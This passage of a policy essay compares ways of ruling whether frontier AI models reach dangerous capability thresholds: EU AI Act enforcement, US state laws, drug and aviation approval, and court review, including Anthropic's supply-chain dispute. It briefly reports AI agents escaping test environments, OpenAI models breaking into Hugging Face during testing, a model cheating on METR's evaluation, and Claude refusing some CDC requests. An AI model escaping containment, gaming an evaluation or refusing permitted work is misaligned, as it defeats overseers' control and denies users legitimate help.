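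The Commission can decide that a model belongs in the regulated class, and the developer decides how dangerous it is within that class. The AI Office can challenge the developer's decision by asking questions, running an evaluation or demanding that the developer reduce a risk. No American authority can do as much under a published procedure. But the developer decides first, and its decision stands until the Office has gathered enough evidence to object.

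Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are among those who signed an open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objecting that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including the figures for computing power. Those figures also matter for the presumption, since a count is only as certain as the records behind it.

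### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes informal dialogue with companies as "a first tool of choice", with the formal powers in reserve.

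The AI Office took its first formal step later that month, when it sent requests for information to companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

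On 6 November the Office put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that investigations were possible but requests for information always come first.

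By early December no designation, decision on a rebuttal, panel alert or evaluation had become public, although the panel had held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control. The Commission is supposed to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer has tried the argument in the example or whether it worked.

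Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the lack of public rulings may mean the dialogues are working. It could also reflect a gap in the law. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt whether the Act covers incidents during tests before a model's release, since it generally exempts research and development. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model broke out and affected the European market. If the specialists are right, the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, even though the Commission might have been notified about the model before training began.

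The AI Office is also still deciding which evaluators to trust. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, asks what access embedded evaluators should have and who could grade them, and suggests the AI Office as one possible grader.

### American states make developers keep their word

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the European example would fall well outside it. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

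SB 53 doesn't make the attorney general responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced "not reached" while hiding a test result that strongly suggested otherwise could be breaking the law, but one that weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong probably wouldn't be. Vague frameworks would also make a breach hard to prove.

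New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, ended up close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have disputed a company's judgement of the model itself. The governor's amendments replaced that ban with a requirement that developers publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

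Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028, but they only check compliance. An auditor might find that a company skipped a test its framework required, but would not have to decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside assessors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would go further by letting private bodies make a ruling of their own.

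| Law or bill | Who rules on the model | Does the ruling leave the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk label | The Commission, if it disputes the developer's case | Yes |
| EU code of practice, risk tiers | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | No |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | No; it must disclose and follow its framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | No; it must disclose and follow its framework |
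| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, with yearly compliance audits | No |
| California, AB 1405 (bill) | Nobody new; it regulates auditors | No |
| California, SB 813 (bill, as introduced) | A private body licensed by the state | Yes, for developers that volunteer |

### Private bodies with a public licence

SB 813 is the best-known attempt to create independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against safety goals. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's non-profit, backs the idea and the bill. Under the bill as introduced, the attorney general would choose the organisations, which would certify developers and could withdraw certification. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that its model caused.

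Supporters argue that specialised private bodies could hire better staff and update their tests faster than a state agency, while the government kept control of the goals. A certificate that protects developers from lawsuits would also give them a reason to submit to checks that no law requires. But the certificate would be valuable to them even if the checks were poor, a problem credit ratings also had once regulators began relying on them. If several bodies held licences, a developer could pick the most lenient.

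The state's power to revoke a licence is the main protection against this. In the earlier example of a paid evaluator, the cut-off was 0.5 when only one miss in ten came to light. If an exposed miss did the evaluator damage of 100 instead of 20, because it could lose its licence, the cut-off would fall to 0.1, the same as the public's. The threat works only if the attorney general is willing to close down a body that several large companies depend on, and has the expertise to recognise a bad certificate.

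Federal bills have made less use of such organisations. The VET AI Act, sponsored by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors and study how to certify them, but it would not give the assessors' findings legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. Independent assessors could contribute to the programme, but the department would run it, and developers would not need a private body's certificate to deploy.

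## Should a regulator approve models as medicines are approved?

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has examined tests of it and explicitly agreed. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal propose a requirement for AI developers much like the one American drug makers have faced since 1938. In 1937, a company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts this case and proposes a similar approval system for AI.

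Under the weaker 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the maker could sell it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days, required trials showing that a drug works, and barred makers from selling a new drug until the agency had approved it.

### Who does what in drug approval

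1. The maker tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. It can start them if the agency doesn't object within 30 days.
2. Before the large final trials, the maker and the agency usually agree on what to measure, how many patients to enrol and what result would count as success.
3. The maker pays for the trials, runs them and hands over the results patient by patient.
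4. FDA statisticians redo the analysis. Inspectors visit some of the trial sites to compare the original records with what the maker submitted.
5. In difficult cases, a committee of outside experts debates the evidence in public and votes. The vote is only advice.
6. FDA officials rule. They can demand further studies, and can later restrict the drug or withdraw approval.

Drug makers, like AI developers, produce most of the evidence about their own products. But the FDA helps design the trials that decide approval and can check the companies' calculations afterwards.

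The FDA takes two months to accept an application for a new drug, then aims to finish a standard review within ten months, or six for a drug that might greatly improve treatment. Trials usually take far longer than the review. Pfizer and BioNTech requested emergency authorisation for the first Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020 and received it 21 days later. Reviewers had seen much of the data as it arrived, and an emergency authorisation requires less proof than full approval, which followed in August 2021.

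Companies pay for much of this through user fees, which Congress introduced for drugs in 1992 to speed up reviews. The fees supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human medicines. A drug maker pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approves it. The FDA doesn't lose a customer by refusing, because the maker has no other American regulator to go to, whereas a bond issuer can switch to a more generous rating agency. The fees do give the industry influence over the timetable for reviews. Congress renews them every five years, after the agency has negotiated performance targets with drug companies, and many of the targets concern speed.

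### Aducanumab

The biotechnology company Biogen developed aducanumab to treat Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 it stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other still showed no benefit.

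In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and the other was uncertain. The agency's statisticians also objected. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through accelerated approval, a faster route that allows a decision based on a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the reduction in amyloid. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm that patients benefited.

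Three committee members resigned. The committee had voted on whether the drug slowed patients' decline, but the FDA approved it on the grounds that clearing amyloid would probably slow decline, a question it hadn't asked the committee. A congressional investigation reported in December 2022 that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been unusually close and poorly documented. In 2025 the health department's inspector general also raised concerns about the approval.

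Biogen had set the price at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay only for patients in clinical trials, and few others took the drug. The FDA never ruled that the drug didn't work, but Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it and end the confirmatory trial.

There were reasonable arguments for the agency's decision. Patients had few options, and two later drugs that also clear amyloid modestly slowed decline in their trials. But the episode shows that an advisory vote can do little when another body has the authority. The committee couldn't stop the approval, though its public vote gave doctors, insurers and Congress a reason to examine the approval more closely.

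Making the advice binding would give the decision to part-time experts who don't answer for the consequences. An AI regulator could instead be required to publish a reply whenever it departs from its advisers' advice, and to consult them again if it wants to rule on different grounds. The same rule would be useful for the European Commission, which can also decline to act on an alert from its scientific panel.

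### How sure should a regulator be?

A drug trial can mislead a regulator because a useless drug may look effective by luck, or an effective one may seem to fail. By convention, trial designers limit the chance of the first mistake to 2.5% and the chance of the second to about 20%. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) worked out which limits would minimise the total harm to patients.

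They assumed that a drug either works to a fixed degree or does nothing except cause side effects, with even odds before the trial. On a scale where death is 1, they put the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. The harm from refusing a drug that works is the severity of the disease, which they estimated from American figures on deaths and disability. If we leave aside harm during the trial itself, the regulator should approve when the probability that the drug works is greater than:

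0.07/(0.07 + severity)

This has the same form as the cut-off for ruling that a model has reached a threshold. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, it gives 0.07/0.78, or about 9%. The table also shows the limits on wrongful approval that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated by choosing the trial size and the pass mark together.

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds | Best limit on approving a useless drug |
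|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version, gives similar figures of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The numbers depend on rough assumptions, particularly the even odds and the single figure for side effects. The looser limit for Alzheimer's wouldn't have settled the aducanumab dispute, which was about two trials that contradicted each other.

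Critics of the FDA think it is too reluctant to approve drugs because it is blamed more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market group FEE, argues that newspapers can identify the victims of a bad drug, while those who die because they lacked a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator could face the same pressure to refuse approval.

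The finding suggests that a regulator should not hold all models to a single standard of proof. It should require much stronger evidence of safety when missing a capability could lead to an epidemic than when it could lead to more convincing scam emails. But the argument for leniency applies less well to AI than to medicine. A patient with pancreatic cancer accepts the risk of a doubtful drug in the hope of living longer, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that made it possible.

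### What carries over to AI

A regulator could apply the burden of proof used for medicines to AI models. If the evidence on a drug is inconclusive, the maker can't sell it, so the maker has a reason to produce better evidence. American senators were considering a mild version of this in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

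Agreeing on the test beforehand would also help, since METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. Access to raw data may be even more useful for AI than for drugs. The FDA can recalculate a trial's results but can't easily give the drug to the same patients again. An AI regulator with the developer's logs could look for cheating or poor prompting, then run the same model again with better tools.

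Monitoring after approval matters for both medicines and models because tests can miss rare failures. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). The same arithmetic applies to a model whose safeguards hold in 3,000 similar attempts to get past them. Attackers would find any remaining weakness sooner than random attempts would, because they search for it and share what works.

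However, regulators can be slow to act on bad trial results. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a model much faster if the model runs only on the developer's servers.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug trials usually have an agreed endpoint, such as survival or a patient's score on a memory test. A capability such as "could break into many hardened systems" has no agreed endpoint. A benchmark score is like the amyloid measurement, a quick substitute that may or may not predict what matters. A regulator that approved models on benchmark scores would therefore grant something like accelerated approval every time, and would need slower studies to confirm its rulings.

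A pill also stays the same after approval, while a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards can change. The FDA already has this problem with medical software. Since 2022, makers have been able to agree with the agency on a plan of future changes and then make them without a new application. A Senate draft described in ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* would let the FDA review software modifications on a rolling basis. An AI regulator could approve a model for use with specified tools and safeguards, and review the approval again when those change.

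The third difference is how long the product lasts. A drug may sell under patent for a decade or more, so a ten-month review takes up a small part of that time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. A ten-month review of Opus 5 would have ended long after Opus 5.5 replaced it. Even a 21-day review would take up about a sixth of a four-month lead over a rival.

Approval before sale would also miss the danger from models still inside the company. An untested drug in a laboratory freezer endangers few people, but OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use among the main obstacles to its plan.

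### Aircraft instead of medicines

Partly for these reasons, several proposals take aviation as their model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft design through a process that begins well before the finished aircraft flies. *Certified Safe* adapts this to AI:

1. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It describes the model, forecasts its abilities and agrees to security measures.
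2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. The developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. Approval comes with conditions on how the developer may deploy the model and what it must monitor afterwards.

The second step is probably the hardest, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or reliable tests for all of them.

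In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) sets out the FAA-style plan mentioned earlier. He wants compulsory testing, by a federal agency or authorised private organisations, for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. To stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, the framework suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases.

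One of the framework's options for limiting the agency's power would let it intervene only if required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect developers from political favouritism, but because the agency couldn't act on its own view of the danger, it couldn't overrule a competent evaluator who wrongly found a model safe. The FDA, by contrast, could overrule its advisers on aducanumab when they thought the evidence too weak.

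CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic later circulated. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The burden of proof would be on the government, whereas a drug maker has to show that its product deserves approval.

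Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way. A model that failed its review could not go on sale. Sexton wants vetting to continue after release and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. Every decision should be reversible and open to public view as far as possible. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the vetting.

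He also identifies a gap in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that relies on private verifiers. The bill would not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether the public should have access to it. Verifiers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model, even during development.

| Proposal | Who assesses the model | Who can block it |
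|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The developer, through experiments agreed with the regulator | The regulator, from before training |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| Sexton's first option | CAISI | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal's much stricter framework would require federal approval for high-risk systems and make AI companies obtain a public charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

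### Delay, capacity and incumbents

Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Amodei says drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants the FDA to move faster as AI produces more of them. This is consistent with his call for stricter rules on AI, because he expects AI to make drugs more predictable, while the dangers of AI itself are new. But the delays he describes are an example of what can happen when the assumptions behind an approval system go out of date.

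A review can be quick, as the vaccine's was, if regulators see the evidence as it arrives and put other work aside. An AI regulator could do the same by starting during training, and might then finish within the 30 days that the voluntary American review allows. De Mooy's plan would allow a model to be released by default when time runs out, which would bring back the kind of automatic approval that Congress abolished for drugs in 1962.

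No agency could currently do this work. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, more than ABC News later reported, and wants at least $100 million a year. User fees could raise that much if developers paid $5 million for each of 20 major models a year. That would add little to training costs, which *Certified Safe* already put above $100 million in 2024. Developers would have to pay whatever the ruling and have no choice of reviewer, or the system would lose the FDA's advantage over rating agencies. Money wouldn't immediately produce qualified testers, though. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, since most of the machinery it needs doesn't exist yet.

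A demanding process also favours companies that can afford lawyers and security teams. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly address this by exempting small companies, but they would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. It would be fairer to charge newcomers less for the same review, as the FDA does when it waives the fee for a small company's first application.

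Any of these systems would probably need a new law. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that existing statutes let the president compel developers to submit models for vetting, and suggest a voluntary test period of two or three weeks instead. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block models and to override state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic Senate seats, which is 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every senator votes.

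## Can a court decide whether a level has been reached?

Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, so the judge would have to determine what the model could do. Under most of the other proposals, a regulator would rule first, and a developer whose product was blocked might then sue. The judge in that case would have the easier job of checking whether the regulator made its finding lawfully, which lawyers call judicial review, and would not have to decide afresh what the model can do.

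### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court. In his *Complaint* (2024), he asked for a "judicial determination" that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, was AGI. He sought the same ruling on Q*, a system he believed OpenAI was developing, or on OpenAI's other upcoming models. The contract described earlier excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence.

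Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, though the words "still incomplete" weaken his case about as much as the rest of the quotation supports it. He had no test results for Q* because he had no access to it.

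Musk also accepted that the contract left the decision to OpenAI's board, but argued that the directors appointed after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 lacked the expertise and independence to make it. That argument supports having somebody independent decide, but a judge or jury would have even less expertise. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* noted that it was unclear how either could tell whether a model was AGI.

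The state court never had to decide whether the level had been reached. It classed the case as complex and gave it to a single judge, Local News Matters reported, but Musk withdrew it in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court that August. Fortune (2024) pointed out that one of his demands, the release of OpenAI's research on GPT-4, would also have helped his own AI company.

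By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limits as three years for the charity claim and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". No judge or jury in either case ruled on whether any model was AGI.

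### How a trial would work

Suppose a hospital asks a federal court to declare that a model has reached a level at which the law requires its developer to restrict it. Because federal courts decide only live disputes, the hospital must first establish standing by showing that the developer's conduct has injured it or is about to, and that a court order would help. A hospital that the model had already attacked could probably sue, but one that only feared an attack might not be able to. An agency could sue earlier if a statute allowed it.

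The hospital would then have to prove its case. In most civil trials, the claimant must show that its version is more likely than not, so p has to be above 0.5. In the first worked example, the public's cut-off was 0.1 and the developer's was 0.5. Even an impartial court would therefore apply the developer's cut-off, and the hospital would lose at p = 0.3. Congress could avoid this by changing what the claimant has to prove. For example, it could let a court restrict a model if the claimant proves there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the model has reached the level.

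Courts are much better at getting evidence than most other adjudicators. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. An expert could probably get permission to test the model without its safeguards, under a confidentiality order. Gold and Delouya report that the evidence in Musk's case included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as the diaries of OpenAI's president. Apollo's evaluators inside OpenAI have no comparable power. A claimant in court still has to know roughly what to ask for, though, and a judge can refuse excessive demands.

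Each side would also hire experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to exclude expert evidence that doesn't rest on a reliable method. Judges consider several questions:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it?
- How often does it give the wrong answer?
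- Are there standards for carrying it out?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

An expert who relied on METR's time horizons would have good answers to some of these questions, because METR publishes its method. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it scored cheating, so an expert who relied on one of them would struggle with the questions about errors and standards. A judge might exclude the expert's opinion even if the test were sound. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and the gap between a benchmark score and the ability to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" is wide.

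If the judge excludes the hospital's only expert, the hospital will probably lose before trial, even though nobody has found that the model falls short of the level. If the judge admits experts from both sides, people without technical training have to choose between specialists paid by the parties. A judge can appoint a neutral expert but rarely does, and would have to choose from the same small group everyone else is trying to hire.

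### Reviewing an agency's finding

Judicial review avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose a statute lets an agency restrict any model that "can disable critical infrastructure", and the agency rules that a particular model can. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court would ask roughly four questions:

| Question | What the court would check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Does the statute cover this model and allow this restriction? |
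| Procedure | Did the right official decide, after taking the required steps? |
| Reasons | Did the agency explain how it got from the tests to the ruling, and deal with important objections? |
| Evidence | Could a reasonable official have reached this ruling on the evidence the agency had? |

The court normally looks only at the agency's own record. It doesn't commission new tests or decide which side is probably right about the model.

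Courts defer heavily to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the nuclear regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The Supreme Court upheld the rule unanimously. It said a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what a new model could do to systems it has never attacked seems to be such a prediction.

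Courts defer less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. In the example, the court would decide whether a hospital's billing system counts as "critical infrastructure", and would defer to the agency on whether the model could disable it. Congress can still let the agency decide what counts as critical by writing "infrastructure that the agency considers critical" into the statute.

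Deference also limits what review can correct. If reasonable experts could put p anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and the statute's cut-off is 0.5, a court would uphold a ruling of either "reached" or "not reached". Review would therefore rarely catch the kind of political favouritism described earlier.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, though not about a capability level, shows how much judicial review can depend on the statute and the judges. The company had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, and Anthropic sued in both six days later.

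In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) deals with all four of the questions in the table:

- The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and openly refusing a contract term isn't sabotage.
- The regulations required a risk assessment by the department's intelligence chief, but the official who was negotiating with Anthropic wrote it.
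- The department first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later it dropped that claim and relied on the risk of tampered updates.
- The entire justification was a four-page memo, which the department prepared one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had argued, in language close to that of *Baltimore Gas*, that its predictions about supply-chain risk deserved the most deference. Lin answered that even maximum deference couldn't justify a prediction of sabotage that had no articulable basis.

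Lin needed very little technical knowledge to reach this result. An Anthropic executive explained in a declaration that the company can't access its models once the department has deployed them. Lin used this as background and said she wasn't using it to judge whether the department's decision was correct.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security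 was at stake. That is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, under which judges are supposed to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from what seems to be the same incident. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. majority counted the refusals as evidence of risk even though Anthropic had later resolved them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic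 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court still hadn't decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026) expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, one label is blocked and the other remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

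An agency that ruled on a model's cyber capability could expect at least as much deference, because the subject is technical and involves national security. Judges can also read classified evidence in private, so the developer can't respond to it. Courts might have little power to review some decisions. The June 2026 executive order creates no enforceable rights. Congress has exempted export controls, which were used against Fable 5, from the usual judicial review, so developers can challenge them mainly on constitutional grounds.

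### Challenging the label in Europe

A developer that disagrees with a European Commission decision on systemic risk normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The court checks the Commission's powers, procedure and reading of the law. On complex technical questions it looks only for a manifest error, but this includes examining whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. If the Commission has also imposed a fine, the court can change the amount.

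No court case about whether an AI model had reached a capability level was publicly known by early December 2026. The closest precedent comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a platform above a certain size is a "gatekeeper" with special duties. As with the AI Act's presumption about computing power, a company can rebut this only with arguments that "manifestly" call it into question. The Commission rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in September 2023. The General Court upheld the label in July 2024 because the errors it found in the Commission's assessment didn't change the outcome. An AI developer that trained a model with well over 10²⁵ operations would probably find the AI Act's presumption similarly hard to rebut.

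### Months of litigation, weeks between models

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Musk's first complaint to the federal verdict | 27 months |
| ByteDance's challenge, which the court expedited | 8 months |
| Anthropic's suit in Washington to the ruling, also expedited | 200 days |
| Anthropic's suit in California to the final ruling | 171 days |
| Anthropic's request in Washington to suspend the label, to the refusal | 28 days |
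| Anthropic's suit in California to the temporary order | 17 days |
| Release of Claude Opus 5 to release of Opus 5.5 | About 2 months |

Most of these cases were quick, but an American federal civil case that goes to trial typically takes around three years. During the 200 days of the Washington case, Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A final ruling that an old model had reached a level might still be useful, since its successors are probably at least as capable, but a ruling that it had not reached the level would be almost no evidence about them.

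A court can issue an interim order, which holds until the final decision, quickly enough to matter. In a 1986 case Judge Richard Posner wrote the test for granting one as a formula much like the one used here for capability rulings. The court should grant the order if the chance that the claimant is right, multiplied by the harm from refusing it, exceeds the chance that the claimant is wrong, multiplied by the harm from granting it. Under this formula, with the public's losses from the first worked example, a court would restrain the model at p = 0.3. But the Supreme Court has said since 2008 that claimants must show they are likely to win. Some courts relax this requirement when the harms are very one-sided, but others would refuse the order at p = 0.3.

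Judges can also weigh the harms differently. The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label at issue in its case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

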